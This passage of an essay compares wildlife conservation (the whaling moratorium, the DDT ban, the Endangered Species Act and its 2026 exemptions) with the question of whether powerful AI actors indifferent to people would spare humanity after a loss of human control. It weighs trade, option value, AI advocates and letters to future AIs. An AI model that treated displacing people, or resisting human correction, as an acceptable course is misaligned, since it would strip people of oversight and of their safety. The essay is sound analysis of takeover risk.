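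**Trade with others who care.** AI actors that were indifferent to people might spare them if actors who cared paid them to. Suppose the actors who care own 1 percent of all resources, and each of the others would give up a ten-thousandth of what it owns by sparing Earth. The actors who care could cover the whole loss with about 1 percent of their own wealth. However, any actor large enough to ruin the atmosphere by itself could demand much more than it would lose.

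A more speculative version, which philosophers call acausal trade, involves parties who can never meet. Each side predicts what the other would do and acts to earn a reward from it. For example, humans elsewhere in the universe who had kept control of their AI might do something in their region that a distant AI wanted, if they predicted that it would spare the people in its own region. Christiano thinks considerations like this matter more than kindness for its own sake. Habryka objects that they depend on humans having some chance of ending up in control, since otherwise humans would have nothing to offer.

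Yudkowsky mentions the possibility that an AI would store people and sell them to aliens a billion years later. The wildlife counterpart is a reserve funded by foreign donors and tourists. Tourists pay to see living animals, so a photograph of an extinct tiger would not earn the same income, but the aliens might accept a recording of people instead of the people themselves.

**Caution about irreversible acts.** An AI unsure of its future needs might keep people in case they turned out to matter. This is the option value that someone might place on whooping cranes. Let *c* be the cost of sparing people, *p* the chance that they later prove valuable, *V* how valuable they would then be, and *r* the share of that value that records could supply. A purely selfish AI would spare people if:

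c < p × V × (1 − r)

Suppose keeping people alive uses a billionth of an AI's resources, and there is one chance in a million that they will later be worth 1 percent of those resources to the AI. Without records of people, the expected benefit is ten times the resources used, so the AI keeps them alive. If records could supply 99 percent of the value, the expected benefit of keeping people alive falls to a tenth of the resources used, and the AI has no reason to do so.

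The possibility of keeping records instead of living people is also the main objection to relying on scientific interest or distant buyers. Early AI actors would have poorer records and weaker simulations, so living people would be harder to replace. But sparing them would also require the greatest sacrifice at that stage, and a month's delay could easily outweigh a one-in-a-million chance of some later benefit.

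Conservationists face a similar choice when they freeze tissue from rare animals. The samples might one day help restore a species, but someone who wants cranes to live in the wild would not accept frozen tissue as a substitute. An AI would have the same reason to reject a substitute for living people only if it cared about the people themselves.

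## Advocacy: how those who cared got their way

An AI actor that cared about people for their own sake might be in a small minority. Similarly, most people once had no strong feelings about whales or eagles, but the minority who did ended most commercial whaling and stopped American farmers from spraying DDT, which was wiping out eagles.

### How a few people move many

Someone who doesn't care about whales won't work to save them, but won't work to kill them either, so fairly weak pressure from campaigners may be enough to get whales protected. Campaigners can apply that pressure in several ways.

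Publicity can turn indifference into a mild preference. In 1970 the biologist Roger Payne released a record of humpback whale songs, which became a bestseller. Mark Simmonds of the charity OceanCare, quoted by Humane Society International, recalls that people used to see whales as "huge swimming barrels of oil, blubber and meat" but knew them much better by 1982.

Mild preferences can be enough to change what companies sell. Suppose a supermarket makes 0.1 percent of its sales from whale meat, and 1 percent of its customers would shop elsewhere if it kept selling it. The supermarket would lose a tenth as much in sales by dropping whale meat as by keeping it. Babcock (2013) notes in *Putting a Price on Whales to Save Them* that Amazon removed whale meat from its Japanese site.

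Elections can work the same way. If two candidates have 48 percent of the vote each and the other 4 percent will support whoever protects whales, both candidates have a reason to promise to protect them, as long as nobody else minds much. A lawsuit needs even fewer supporters, because a single judge can order a government to obey a law it has been ignoring. And anyone with enough money can buy land and leave it alone.

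Advocacy is harder when somebody has a lot to lose. Whalers and cotton growers cared about the outcome too, so campaigners had to defeat them or wait until those industries had less to lose.

### The campaign for the whales

Whalers killed nearly 2.9 million large whales between 1900 and 1999, according to *Emptying the oceans* (Rocha, Clapham and Ivashchenko, 2014). NOAA Fisheries' *First Estimate of Number of Whales Killed During Industrial Whaling 1900-1999* (2015) explains that reliable records were hard to find, above all for the Soviet Union. Soviet fleets killed 534,204 whales, and Rocha and colleagues found that the fleets left a third of these out of their reports to the International Whaling Commission, through which governments regulate whaling.

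The "save the whales" movement began in the 1970s, and Freakonomics Radio credits the environmental group Greenpeace with launching it. Campaigners needed three-quarters of the votes cast in the International Whaling Commission. In 1980, a proposed ban on killing sperm whales fell short, with 14 of the 24 member nations in favor, six against and four abstaining, according to NZPA-Reuter's *I.W.C. rejects bid to ban sperm-whale hunt*. If one opponent had switched sides, the ban would have passed 15 to 5. Conservationists burned a replica of the Canadian flag outside the hotel because Canada had opposed the ban although it was not a whaling nation.

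Two years later the commission had 38 members, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Whaling authority pushes a touchy ban on hunting* (1982). In Brighton, demonstrators sang on the seafront and there were effigies of whales (Reuters' *International Whaling Commission's (IWC) vote to ban commercial whaling upsets Japanese*, 1982). On July 23, 1982, the members voted 25 to 7, with five abstentions, for a moratorium on all commercial whaling from 1986 (EBSCO's *International Whaling Ban Goes into Effect*). The moratorium had 11 more supporters than in 1980 and about as many opponents. Much of the gain probably came from countries that had joined in the meantime and had no whaling industry to protect, so the campaign seems to have won more by changing who voted than by changing whalers' minds.

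The Environmental Investigation Agency's *Celebrating the global ban on commercial whaling* (2022) credits public anger about cruelty and falling whale numbers with winning over the majority. The agency is a campaign group, so it has an interest in that explanation.

### How one population recovered

The recovery of the humpback whales that breed off eastern South America is one of the best documented. *Assessing the recovery of an Antarctic predator from historical exploitation* (Zerbini, Adams and colleagues, 2019) estimates that they numbered nearly 27,000 in 1830. Whalers set up stations on the island of South Georgia in 1904 and caught nearly 25,000 humpbacks in about twelve years. By the mid-1950s only about 450 were left (95 percent interval 200 to 1,400). The population is now back to about 93 percent of its original size (interval 73 to 100 percent).

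Nobody counted whales in 1830. The team started from recent surveys, including one that found about 20,400 whales in 2012, and used catch records to work out how many there must have been before. Their model of each year's change is:

N(t+1) = N(t) + r × N(t) × [1 − (N(t)/K)^z] − C(t) × L

*N* is the number of whales, *K* is the number the ocean can support, and *r* is the population's maximum growth rate. *C* is the number whalers landed, and *L* corrects for those they struck but lost. The team set *z* at 2.39, so the population adds the most whales each year when it is at about 60 percent of *K*.

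When only 450 whales are left, the part in square brackets is almost 1, so the population grows at nearly the full rate. If that rate is 8 percent, it adds 36 whales in the first year and doubles about every nine years. Getting back to 27,000 would take almost six doublings, or about half a century, even if nobody killed any whales.

An earlier assessment had put the recovery at only 30 percent by the mid-2000s. It relied on an aerial survey that probably missed whales, and it left out the oldest catches. *Alternative method for assessment of southwestern Atlantic humpback whale population status* reports a somewhat lower original population, about 22,900, and a low point of about 305 in 1958. Although the exact numbers are uncertain, the population clearly collapsed and recovered.

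Other populations have done less well. Right whales in the southwestern Atlantic are still at about 9 percent of their original number, according to *Historical reconstruction of the population dynamics of southern right whales*. Humpbacks in the North Pacific doubled to about 33,500 between 2002 and 2012, then fell 20 percent by 2021. *Bellwethers of change* attributes this fall to a loss of prey and points to a severe marine heatwave.

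### Whether the campaign saved them

Governments agreed to protect humpbacks in the mid-1960s, and whalers had stopped catching the South American population by the early 1970s, long before the 1982 vote for a moratorium. That population's recovery shows that whales come back when people stop killing them, but it is weak evidence of what campaigners achieved through the vote.

The world's total catch had also been falling since the early 1960s. Some economists conclude that whaling was failing anyway and that regulation followed its decline. As whales became scarce, each one took more time and fuel to find. Vegetable oils and petroleum products replaced whale oil, and people bought less whale meat as they got richer. Japan ate about 200,000 tons of whale meat a year in the 1960s and now eats roughly 5,000, according to WAMC's *Iceland may stop whaling* (2026). The moratorium must have caused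 some of that fall by cutting the supply.

This explains well why most of the killing had ended before the vote, but less convincingly why the rarest whales survived. Whalers moved from one species to the next as each ran low. A fleet that covered its costs with common whales could also kill any rare one it met at almost no extra cost, so a rare species could die out before the fleet went out of business.

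The bowhead whales of the eastern Arctic died out. In *Saving the Whales*, Allen and Keay (2004) found that, under realistic assumptions, rules designed only to maximise the early Dutch whaling industry's profits would not have saved them. The same rules would have preserved the whales under the usual assumptions of fishery models, but Allen and Keay found those assumptions implausible for this industry.

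Clare Perry of the Environmental Investigation Agency told Mongabay that the moratorium "has literally saved the great whales from extinction" (*Global moratorium on whaling a defining moment turns 40*, 2026), but that is probably too strong for most species. More likely, scarcity and substitutes ended large-scale whaling, while earlier protections and then the moratorium stopped whalers from killing off the remaining whales and made it hard to start again. The campaigners had an easier task in 1982 than they would have had in 1950, because the industry had already shrunk.

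Their victory has lasted, though not securely. In 2006 members of the commission voted 33 to 32 to call the moratorium "no longer necessary" (Herro, *Another close call for the whaling moratorium*), but lifting it required a much larger majority. At a meeting that ended in October 2026, supporters of a path back to commercial whaling failed again (Mongabay, *International Whaling Commission rejects push to revive commercial whaling*, 2026).

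Norway, Japan and Iceland still hunt whales commercially, but they often catch fewer than their quotas allow. Norway raised its minke whale quota to 1,641 for 2026, an increase its authorities attributed largely to unused quota from earlier seasons (IceNews' *Norway faces concerns as whaling quota increases for 2026* (2026)). Japan Today's *Japan lands 1st catch of year as whaling season begins off Hokkaido* reports a catch of 88 minke whales the previous year, against a quota of 144. Iceland cancelled its hunts in 2024 and 2025, partly because demand was weak, according to The Straits Times' *Iceland kills first whales since 2023, resuming commercial hunt* (2026). Its whalers resumed hunting in 2026 and had caught 80 fin whales by September 9.

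Iceland's government plans to submit a bill in February that could ban whaling, according to AsiaOne's *Iceland to consider whaling ban, potentially leaving Norway and Japan isolated* (2026). *Iceland's Last Whaling Company Shrugs Off Threat Of Permanent Ban* (Gronholt-Pedersen, 2026) reports that the country's last active whaling company expects to survive this attempt, as it survived earlier ones.

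None of this protects whales from people who aren't hunting them. Only 382 North Atlantic right whales are left, according to Head Topics' *North Atlantic right whale calving season strong but population declines to 382* (2026). They had 24 calves in the latest season, the most since 2009, but the latest population estimate is still down 2 percent. Ships hit them and fishing gear entangles them, and it is harder to campaign against the speed of cargo ships than against whaling. The US government has paused new protective measures until 2028, and the House of Representatives has voted to extend the pause to 2035.

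### The bald eagle and DDT

Advocates can also stop harm that nobody intended, as they did for the bald eagle. Congress banned killing bald eagles in 1940, except in Alaska, but their numbers still collapsed after the Second World War.

The cause was DDT, an insecticide that farmers and towns began to spray in large amounts in the late 1940s. Rain washed it into rivers and lakes, where tiny animals absorbed it. Fish ate those animals, and eagles ate the fish. Animals store DDT in their fat and get rid of it very slowly, so the concentration rises at each step. If it rises tenfold each time, three steps multiply it by a thousand.

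An eagle's body turns DDT into a related chemical, DDE, which reduces the calcium that reaches the eggshell. The adults looked healthy, but their eggs broke when the birds sat on them. Because an eagle can live for more than twenty years, people kept seeing adult birds long after the nests had begun to fail.

Charles Broley, a retired banker, used to put identification rings on about 150 eaglets a year in Florida. In 1958 he searched more than 100 miles of coast and found one eaglet. Rachel Carson, a marine biologist, told his story in her 1962 book *Silent Spring*, which made millions of people worry about pesticides. She suspected that insecticides were to blame, but nobody yet knew that eggshells were thinning. In 1967 the British biologist Derek Ratcliffe weighed eggs from old collections and found that the shells of several birds of prey had suddenly become thinner in the late 1940s.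 Joseph Hickey and Daniel Anderson found the same change in American bald eagles a year later. Researchers then fed captive ducks and kestrels DDE, which forms when DDT breaks down, and these birds also laid thin-shelled eggs.

Other campaigners went to court. In 1966 a group on Long Island, New York, sued the local mosquito control commission over its use of DDT, and in 1967 they founded the Environmental Defense Fund. The fund pressed the federal government to withdraw DDT, and in 1971 an appeals court ordered the new Environmental Protection Agency to begin formal proceedings. After seven months of hearings, the agency's hearing examiner recommended keeping the essential uses. William Ruckelshaus, who ran the agency, overruled him in June 1972 and banned nearly all remaining uses from the end of the year. The ban did not depend on farmers or most voters caring about eagles.

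But the farmers did have replacements. For cotton, which accounted for most of the remaining DDT use, the main one was methyl parathion, which breaks down much faster than DDT but is far more poisonous to the people who handle it. American use of DDT had already fallen from about 80 million pounds in 1959 to about 12 million by the early 1970s, partly because insects had become resistant to it. As with whaling, advocates won against DDT when it had already lost much of its value.

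| Year | Known nesting pairs of bald eagles, US except Alaska and Hawaii |
|---|---|
| 1963 | 417 or 487 (the Fish and Wildlife Service has published both) |
| 1974 | 791 |
| 2006 | 9,789 |
| 2019 | about 71,500 |

The last figure comes from a new survey method, so part of the final jump reflects better counting. Eagles also gained other protections in the 1970s, including the Endangered Species Act, which makes it hard to say how much of the increase came from the ban. Breeding success is a more direct test. In northwestern Ontario, James Grier found that young per breeding site fell from 1.26 in 1966 to 0.46 in 1974, then rose to 1.12 by 1981 as DDE in the eggs declined. DDT was probably the main cause of the failed nests, and restricting it made the recovery possible.

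The DDT case is encouraging for people threatened by a by-product of industry, but waste heat would be much harder to avoid. DDT was a single product, and other chemicals could do its job. Every source of energy produces waste heat, so AI actors would have to limit their industry on Earth or move it elsewhere.

### Buying land instead of winning votes

In the early 1930s hunters gathered every autumn on a ridge in Pennsylvania to shoot migrating hawks, and the state paid a bounty for goshawks. Rosalie Edge, a campaigner from New York, could not have won a vote there. In 1934 she leased about 1,400 acres of the ridge for $500, with an option to buy it for $3,500, and hired a warden to keep the hunters out. Her sanctuary, Hawk Mountain, still exists. The warden also counted the birds, and Carson later used his figures, in which the share of young birds among the eagles fell from 40 percent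 in the late 1930s to 20 percent in the late 1950s.

The Nature Conservancy, an American charity, has done the same on a much larger scale since 1955, when it helped to buy 60 acres of a river gorge in New York State. Such groups don't need majority support, but they do need a seller, a clear title, and police and courts that will turn trespassers away. If the hunters had ignored Edge's signs and the sheriff had done nothing about it, buying the land would not have stopped the hunting.

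Buying protection for something is harder when nobody owns it. If one whaler is paid to stay in port, the others have more whales to catch. Issues in Science and Technology's *Buying Whales to Save Them* presents a solution in which governments would divide the permitted catch into shares, and conservationists could buy some and leave them unused. The Fraser Institute's *To save the whales buy off the Ahabs* describes a scheme that pays ships to slow down for whales in the Santa Barbara Channel off California. Activists had first asked the government for a speed limit. On the high seas a ship's owner has the right to choose its speed, so it is clear whom to pay.

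People could try to pay AI actors for restraint in the same way, but buying land would not be enough. They would also need an agreement with every actor large enough to ruin the air above it.

### Whether AI actors would include advocates

Animals had no say in decisions such as the whaling vote at Brighton, so they depended on advocates from the species that held power. These advocates had votes, money and the right to sue, and they argued with people who had much the same feelings as they did. If people lost power to AI systems, they would need advocates among those systems.

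A simple test shows how much such advocates could do by paying. Let *s* be the share of all resources that they hold, *k* the fraction of those resources that they would spend on humans, and *c* the cost of sparing humans as a share of all resources. They can pay if:

s × k > c

If the advocates hold 1 percent of all resources and would spend a millionth of that on humans, they would spend one part in 100 million of the total. The table compares this with two costs given earlier: the highest estimate for a patient actor, and the loss from a month's delay to an actor that discounts the future at 5 percent a year.

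| Cost of sparing humans | What the 1 percent minority can pay | Fraction it would have to spend |
|---|---|---|
| One billionth | Ten times the cost | One ten-millionth |
| 0.4 percent | One 400,000th of the cost | 40 percent |

If the smaller amount of resources is needed, a tiny minority with a very slight concern for people is enough. If the larger amount is needed, that slight concern would not be enough even if every AI actor shared it, because together they would give a millionth of all resources, and 4,000 times as much would be needed. A minority would give up 40 percent of what it owned only if it cared about people more than almost anything else, and if the actors were competing, it would then fall far behind and have less to give the next time.

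The test is too easy in one respect, because it assumes that the other actors would not demand more than they lose, and that actors who disliked people would spend nothing to oppose them.

In another respect it is too hard, because advocates don't always have to pay. The 25 countries that voted for the moratorium passed it without compensating the whalers, because they had enough votes in a commission whose rules the whaling countries had accepted. AI advocates could do this too if AI actors had a similar way of making decisions together.

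Among AI systems, there might be no advocates for people at all. Humans differ so much that a few will care about almost anything, including hawks in a state that pays people to shoot them. AI actors might be millions of copies of a handful of models. If one of those models cared about people, *s* could be very large, but if none did, there would be no advocates, however many copies existed. This gives developers some reason to avoid making every system alike if they want people to have advocates later.

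### What people have that wildlife lacked

People would not depend entirely on others to speak for them, because unlike eagles, which could not tell anyone about their eggs, they can describe what they need, object to a plan and offer a compromise. But this helps only if someone with the power to act listens. The Yosemite Indians put their case clearly to Congress, which did not reply. What people say might also gradually lose influence if AI actors made most decisions too quickly for people to comment or thought they could predict what people would say.

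People also own nearly everything at present, so in the test above they could be their own caring minority, and a highly motivated one. If they held 10 percent of all resources and spent a twentieth of that on keeping Earth livable, that would be 0.5 percent of the total, more than even the higher cost.

That position would not last long in a fast-growing economy. If people's wealth stayed the same while total wealth doubled every year, their share would fall from 10 percent to about 0.3 percent in five years. They could then no longer afford to spare Earth if it cost 0.4 percent of the total, though they could easily afford a billionth. The outcome would depend on whether the cost of sparing Earth fell faster than people's share. They would do better to buy lasting commitments early, while they were still rich, provided that AI actors kept their promises.

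Owners can also lose their property without open theft. American Indian tribes held about 138 million acres in 1887, when Congress passed a law to divide their land into individual plots. By 1934 they had about 48 million. The government sold off much of the land as surplus, and many Indians who received plots lost them to taxes, debt or fraud. Their titles depended on institutions that other people ran.

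The third advantage is that humans, for now, decide how to train AI systems. It is the most important because it could produce the advocates that people would need. It could end once AI systems train their successors or become able to resist correction. People could also waste it, because, as the tractor test suggests, it is not enough to teach a system what kindness is.

### Letters to future AI systems

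Some people are already trying to persuade AI systems that do not exist yet. Chakrabarti (2025) published a letter asking advanced AIs to spare humanity and the ecological conditions it needs. The letter updates a 2023 one by James Miller, Olle Häggström, Roman Yampolskiy and Alexander Miller. Chakrabarti hopes the letter will end up in developers' training data, so that a future system will have read it before gaining the power to do harm.

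Chakrabarti mostly assumes an AI reader that neither loves nor hates people, so he appeals to its interests. People might be useful later, and recreating them could take more resources than keeping them. An AI that respected human property would look more trustworthy to future trading partners. Its designers might have hidden a trap in its mind, or it might be living in a simulation they built to test it. Another AI that cared about people might be hiding, and aliens might judge the reader by how it had treated its makers. If it ever built successors, it would want them to follow a norm against destroying one's creators.

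Critics have attacked these arguments one by one, and one critic also addresses future AI systems directly. This critic argues that most of the arguments justify keeping only a few thousand people, perhaps in a space station, rather than leaving billions on Earth, just as preserving sloths doesn't require a billion of them. The argument from markets fails if people have nothing that an AI wants to buy. The critic dismisses the warnings about traps and simulations as uncheckable threats, like the threat of hell, and expects a clever AI to see them as attempted manipulation.

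The objection about numbers is the strongest. It applies to almost every selfish reason for keeping people, and the letter doesn't answer it well. The objection about simulations is weaker. As one reader replied, an AI that has spent its whole training in artificial tests has good reason to suspect it is still in one. But an AI that spared people only for that reason would stop once it was sure the test was over.

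A letter could also work by making it slightly more normal in the training text for an AI to leave people alone. The influence would be very small, since a letter of 10,000 words is a billionth of a ten-trillion-word training set, which may also include rebuttals of the letter. Nobody has shown that such letters change how a model behaves. Chakrabarti himself calls the letter "likely" a "quixotic move" and accepts that an advanced AI could probably refute his arguments.

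The whale campaigners had an easier audience, because they could play recordings of whales that would move some of the people who heard them. Chakrabarti cannot count on his reader to feel anything similar. He also wants other humans to read the letter and improve its arguments. They may be the more useful audience for now, since some of them decide what AI systems learn to care about.

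## Law and enforcement: binding those who do not care

A law can protect animals from people whom conservation campaigns have not persuaded. A developer who doesn't care about manatees may still change his plans if breaking the law would cost him more than obeying it. The fifth premise of the argument from conservation is that rules could bind AI actors in the same way. The US Endangered Species Act of 1973 is among the strictest laws of this kind, and researchers have argued for decades about how well it works.

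### What the Act requires

The Act protects only species that the government has listed. The U.S. Fish and Wildlife Service decides which land and freshwater species to list, and the National Marine Fisheries Service does the same for most sea life. They can list a species as endangered, meaning in danger of extinction, or threatened, meaning likely to become endangered. They also designate critical habitat, the areas most important to the species' survival and recovery.

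Once an animal is on the endangered list, nobody may "take" it, which the statute defines as to "harass, harm, pursue, hunt, shoot, wound, kill, trap, capture, or collect" it, or to attempt to. The ban applies to private owners on their own land, and a knowing violation can bring up to a year in prison. Someone whose lawful project would take listed animals as a side effect can apply for an incidental take permit, which requires a plan to limit the damage.

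Federal agencies must also consult the wildlife services before they build, fund or license anything that may affect a listed species. Suppose an agency wants to license a marina in a bay where manatees feed. If the marina is likely to hurt manatees, the Fish and Wildlife Service writes a biological opinion on whether the marina would jeopardise the species' survival or damage its critical habitat. If it would do neither, the agency can go ahead, within a stated limit on how many manatees the project may incidentally take. Otherwise, the service looks for an alternative, such as a smaller marina with a speed limit for boats. If there is no workable alternative, the agency can't issue the licence unless the Endangered Species Committee grants an exemption.

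People call this committee the God Squad because it can permit an extinction. It has six senior federal officials and one member from each affected state. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Endangered Species Committee (“God Squad”) Exemption of Oil and Gas Activities* (2026), before granting an exemption it normally has to find that the project has no reasonable alternative, that its benefits outweigh those of other courses of action, that it matters to a region or the country, and that the applicant acted in good faith.

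Private citizens can also sue to enforce the Act, even against the government.

### The snail darter

The 1973 Act had no exemption committee. Congress added one because of the snail darter, a fish about three inches long that a biologist discovered in the Little Tennessee River in 1973. The Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal agency, was building the Tellico Dam there. The Fish and Wildlife Service listed the fish in 1975, and opponents of the dam sued. When the case, *Tennessee Valley Authority v. Hill*, reached the Supreme Court in 1978, the dam was almost finished and the government had spent more than $100 million on it.

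The Court stopped the dam by six votes to three. Chief Justice Warren Burger wrote that Congress had meant to halt extinction "whatever the cost", so judges could not weigh the fish against the money. He didn't claim that this was wise policy.

Congress created the committee within months. In January 1979 the committee unanimously refused to exempt Tellico. One member, the economist Charles Schultze, pointed out that although the dam was about 95 percent complete, its benefits did not justify the cost of finishing it. On the same day the committee exempted the Grayrocks Dam in Wyoming, on conditions meant to protect whooping cranes downstream. Legislators who wanted Tellico then used a clause in a spending bill to exempt it from the Act, and the reservoir began to fill that November.

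The snail darter survived anyway. Biologists moved some of the fish to another river while the dispute delayed the reservoir, and others later found more populations. The government took it off the list in 2022.

The rule was strong enough to stop a federal agency that had no interest in the fish, but it lasted only until people with the power to rewrite it wanted an exception. The economic case against the dam did not save the river either, since Congress had the dam finished even though its own committee had judged it a bad investment. A rule that bound AI actors "whatever the cost" would have the same weakness if a few of the strongest could amend it when it became inconvenient.

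### How many species the Act has saved

Opponents of the Act often point out that only about 2 percent of listed species have recovered enough to leave the list. *Extinction and the U.S. Endangered Species Act* (Greenwald et al., 2019) argues that most species have not had time to recover. Listed birds had been protected for 36 years on average, while their recovery plans allowed 63. The paper treats the number of extinctions prevented as a better measure, and estimates it at roughly 291.

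This number rests on an assumption about the counterfactual. Greenwald and colleagues assumed that a listed species without the Act would face a 67 percent risk of extinction over a century, a figure from earlier research on endangered species. They multiplied this by the quarter of a century for which the average species had been under protection, and by the number of listed species still alive:

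0.67 × 0.25 × 1,737 ≈ 291

Their result implies the figure of 1,737 species. If the true risk were 20 percent per century, the same calculation would give 87. Dividing a century's risk by four is also a shortcut, and here it gives a cautious estimate. If the risk were the same every year and came to 67 percent over a century, 24 percent of species would be lost in the first 25 years, and the estimate would rise to about 420.

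More seriously, the formula credits the Act with preventing every extinction that did not occur. The result would be the same if some of the species had survived because of the DDT ban or a state reserve, or because they had never been in so much danger.

Greenwald and colleagues also write that the Act has saved more than 99 percent of the species under its protection. That figure is the share that survived, and on the team's assumption, about five in six would have survived those 25 years without the Act. Four species are confirmed extinct since they were listed, and if the 22 that are possibly extinct are gone too, the share that survived falls to a little over 98 percent.

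Noah Greenwald is endangered species co-director at the Center for Biological Diversity, according to KMUW's *Conservationists sound the alarm on Trump’s Endangered Species Act changes* (2026). The Center campaigns for the Endangered Species Act and sues the government over it, so it has an interest in a high estimate. But the paper states its assumptions, so anyone who doubts them can redo the calculation.

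*The Effectiveness of Listing under the U.S. Endangered Species Act* (Ferraro, McIntosh and Ospina, 2006) used a comparison group instead. The study covered 135 listed and 295 unlisted American vertebrates, all endangered in 1993 according to NatureServe, an organisation that scored species from 0 (extinct) to 5 (least endangered). It compared the change in each listed species' score by 2004 with the changes for the four most similar unlisted species. If a listed fish stayed at 2 while its four counterparts fell by half a point on average, the estimated effect of listing would be +0.5.

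Both biology and politics affect which species officials list, so the team had to match species on both. They used each animal's type, size and 1993 score, the number of scientific publications about it, and the environmental voting records of legislators from the states where it lived.

Overall, listing had no statistically significant effect. Listed species that received substantial government money did better than their counterparts, but those that received little or none did considerably worse. The team estimated how strongly an unmeasured factor would have to influence listing to overturn these results. The benefit of listing with money was robust, but the harm from listing without money was less so.

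Even the robust result could partly reflect selection, because officials may spend more on species they expect to recover. Listing one species can also protect unlisted ones in the same stream or forest, which would make the Act look less useful in this comparison than it is.

The two studies conflict less than they seem to. A species can decline for years without dying out, so the Act could prevent many extinctions and still fail to improve the scores of most listed species. The finding about money is more useful here because it suggests that legally protecting a species achieves little unless someone pays for the work that follows.

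The government has seldom paid enough. Greenwald and colleagues cite an estimate that funding covers about 3 percent of what the official recovery plans would cost. In *Too Few, Too Late* (2022), Eberhard, Wilcove and Dobson found that funding per listed species had fallen by nearly half since 1985, and that most species still had dangerously small populations when they were listed.

Delay has been as damaging as lack of money. The Fish and Wildlife Service is supposed to decide within two years whether to list a species, but Greenwald and colleagues report an average of 12. They count 47 species that died out while waiting. They also count 71 listed species that nobody has seen since before they were listed, but this is weaker evidence against the Act than it seems, because 42 of those were last seen before the Act existed.

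### Owners who cut their trees early

Listing a species without providing money might do harm because it gives landowners a reason to get rid of habitat before a protected animal moves in. The red-cockaded woodpecker, for example, nests in old pines in the southeastern United States. An owner who found a colony on his land could lose the right to fell the trees around it.

Suppose a stand of pines is worth 100,000 dollars today and would be worth 150,000 if the owner waited twenty years. If woodpeckers have a 40 percent chance of arriving in that time and making the timber worthless to him, waiting is worth only 90,000 dollars on average, even before accounting for interest, so he does better to cut now. If the chance were 20 percent, waiting would be worth 120,000 and he might leave the trees alone.

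Lueck and Michael (2003), in *Preemptive Habitat Destruction under the Endangered Species Act*, looked for this behaviour in more than 1,000 forest plots in North Carolina between 1984 and 1990. Owners whose plots were closer to woodpecker colonies were more likely to fell their trees, and felled them when the trees were younger. Ferraro and colleagues mention similar findings from a second study of woodpeckers and one of pygmy owls, but they doubt that results from two species represent the whole country.

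The government can reduce the incentive. Since 1995 it has offered agreements to owners who improve habitat, promising not to impose further restrictions if protected animals arrive. These agreements remove the penalty for having good habitat, but an official must negotiate each one and the owner must trust the promise.

### The Gulf exemption of 2026

On 31 March 2026 the committee exempted all federally regulated oil and gas activity in the Gulf of Mexico. It used a clause it had never used before, which says it "shall grant" an exemption if the Secretary of Defense finds that national security requires it. Secretary Pete Hegseth had made that finding on 13 March.

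According to the Congressional Research Service, Hegseth argued that lawsuits over endangered species threatened to stop production in the Gulf. A stoppage would disrupt military operations and benefit adversaries such as Iran and Russia. A Justice Department official says in RTTNews' *Court Dismisses Challenge To Security Exemption For Oil Drilling* (2026) that the Gulf supplies 15 percent of the country's oil.

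In its order, the Endangered Species Committee (2026) concluded that its usual tests do not apply once the Secretary has made such a finding, and that it therefore did not have to look for alternatives or weigh the benefits of drilling against the loss of a species. The Congressional Research Service considers the statute unclear on whether the usual procedure still applies.

The species most at risk is Rice's whale. Government biologists estimated in 2022 that 51 were left. In 2025 the National Marine Fisheries Service found that oil and gas activity could jeopardise the whale's survival without precautions, including measures to stop ships from hitting the whales. The committee's order keeps the protective measures that were already in the agencies' own plans. But the Act no longer requires the agencies to avoid wiping the whale out, and companies that accidentally kill whales during the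 exempted work don't violate it. The exemption covers existing leases and any that the government issues through 2029.

Four environmental groups sued two days after the vote. In Earthjustice's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026), they argue that Congress intended exemptions for cases where a project and a species could not both survive, and that no such conflict existed. Oil production in the Gulf was at a record high with the protections in place. They say Hegseth's finding rests on what a court might order in the future.

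That fear had some basis, because in 2024 a court struck down the biological opinion that Gulf drilling depended on. But the judge delayed the ruling's effect so that the government could write a new opinion, which arrived in time, and drilling never stopped. The evidence for an emergency was therefore weak. The Gulf exemption also covers a whole industry, while the two earlier exemptions, for Grayrocks in 1979 and for logging in spotted owl habitat in 1992, each covered a particular project. The logging exemption did not survive a court challenge.

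So far the lawsuits have mostly been about which court should hear them. In November 2026 a federal district court in Washington dismissed three challenges because the Act sends such cases to the courts of appeals, and it did not settle whether the security finding was justified. Nossaman's *God Squad Litigation Update* (2026) notes that the groups that sued have 60 days to appeal. They had also filed petitions in the appeals courts, but withdrew them after the courts combined them with the oil industry's petitions in the Fifth Circuit. The remaining case there, due for argument on 6 January 2027, is between the oil industry and the government over whether the committee may attach any protective conditions to an exemption.

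### When habitat loss stopped counting as take

The other change of 2026 bears even more directly on side-effect displacement. Since 1975 the Fish and Wildlife Service had defined "harm", one of the ten verbs in the definition of take, to include destroying habitat. From 1981 the definition covered only destruction that actually killed or injured animals, for example by preventing them from feeding or breeding. On 14 July 2026 the government published a rule repealing the definition from 14 September.

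A Fish and Wildlife Service memo from that September day limits what the government now counts as a "take" to an act "intentionally and purposefully directed at a particular animal." According to Chaney's *Tweak to Endangered Species Act could allow widespread development*, the memo adds that changing unoccupied habitat is "never a take, however certain its eventual effect on the species."

About a million Attwater's prairie chickens lived on the coastal grasslands of Texas and Louisiana in the 1900s, according to KMUW. About 200 are left, on less than 1 percent of the original prairie. Under the government's new reading of the law, it is illegal to shoot one of these birds but legal to plough up the grass they need, unless the ploughing is aimed at the birds.

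In the Federal Register's *Rescinding the Definition of “Harm” Under the Endangered Species Act*, the government argues that to "take" a wild animal has traditionally meant to kill or capture it. The other nine verbs in the Act's definition of "take" describe things that people do to particular animals, so, it reasons, "harm" should mean something similar. It adds that Congress dealt with habitat elsewhere in the Act, by funding land purchases and forbidding federal agencies to destroy critical habitat, and would have had little need to do so if the ban on take already covered habitat everywhere.

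Justice Antonin Scalia made this argument in *Babbitt v. Sweet Home* (1995), when logging interests challenged the old definition. The Court rejected it by six votes to three. At the time, courts followed the *Chevron* doctrine and accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear law. The Supreme Court abandoned that doctrine in 2024 and told judges to look for the single best reading. The government concludes that the 1995 decision showed only that the old definition was permissible, and that agencies may now replace it with the reading they consider best.

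Opponents answer that the 1995 majority relied on the Act's text, purpose and history as well as on deference. Congress stated in the Act that it wanted to conserve the ecosystems that endangered species depend on. Congress has also amended the Act since 1995 without changing the definition of take, and opponents interpret this as approval.

The permits for incidental take are the hardest part of the Act for the government to explain. Congress created them in 1982 for take that is not the purpose of an activity, and the majority in 1995 saw this as strong evidence that take can be indirect. If take had to be aimed at a particular animal, few such permits would be needed. The government gives the example of a crew that inevitably catches some endangered fish while fishing for another species, but that crew is not aiming at the endangered fish either. The government's argument about the meaning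 of the verbs is stronger.

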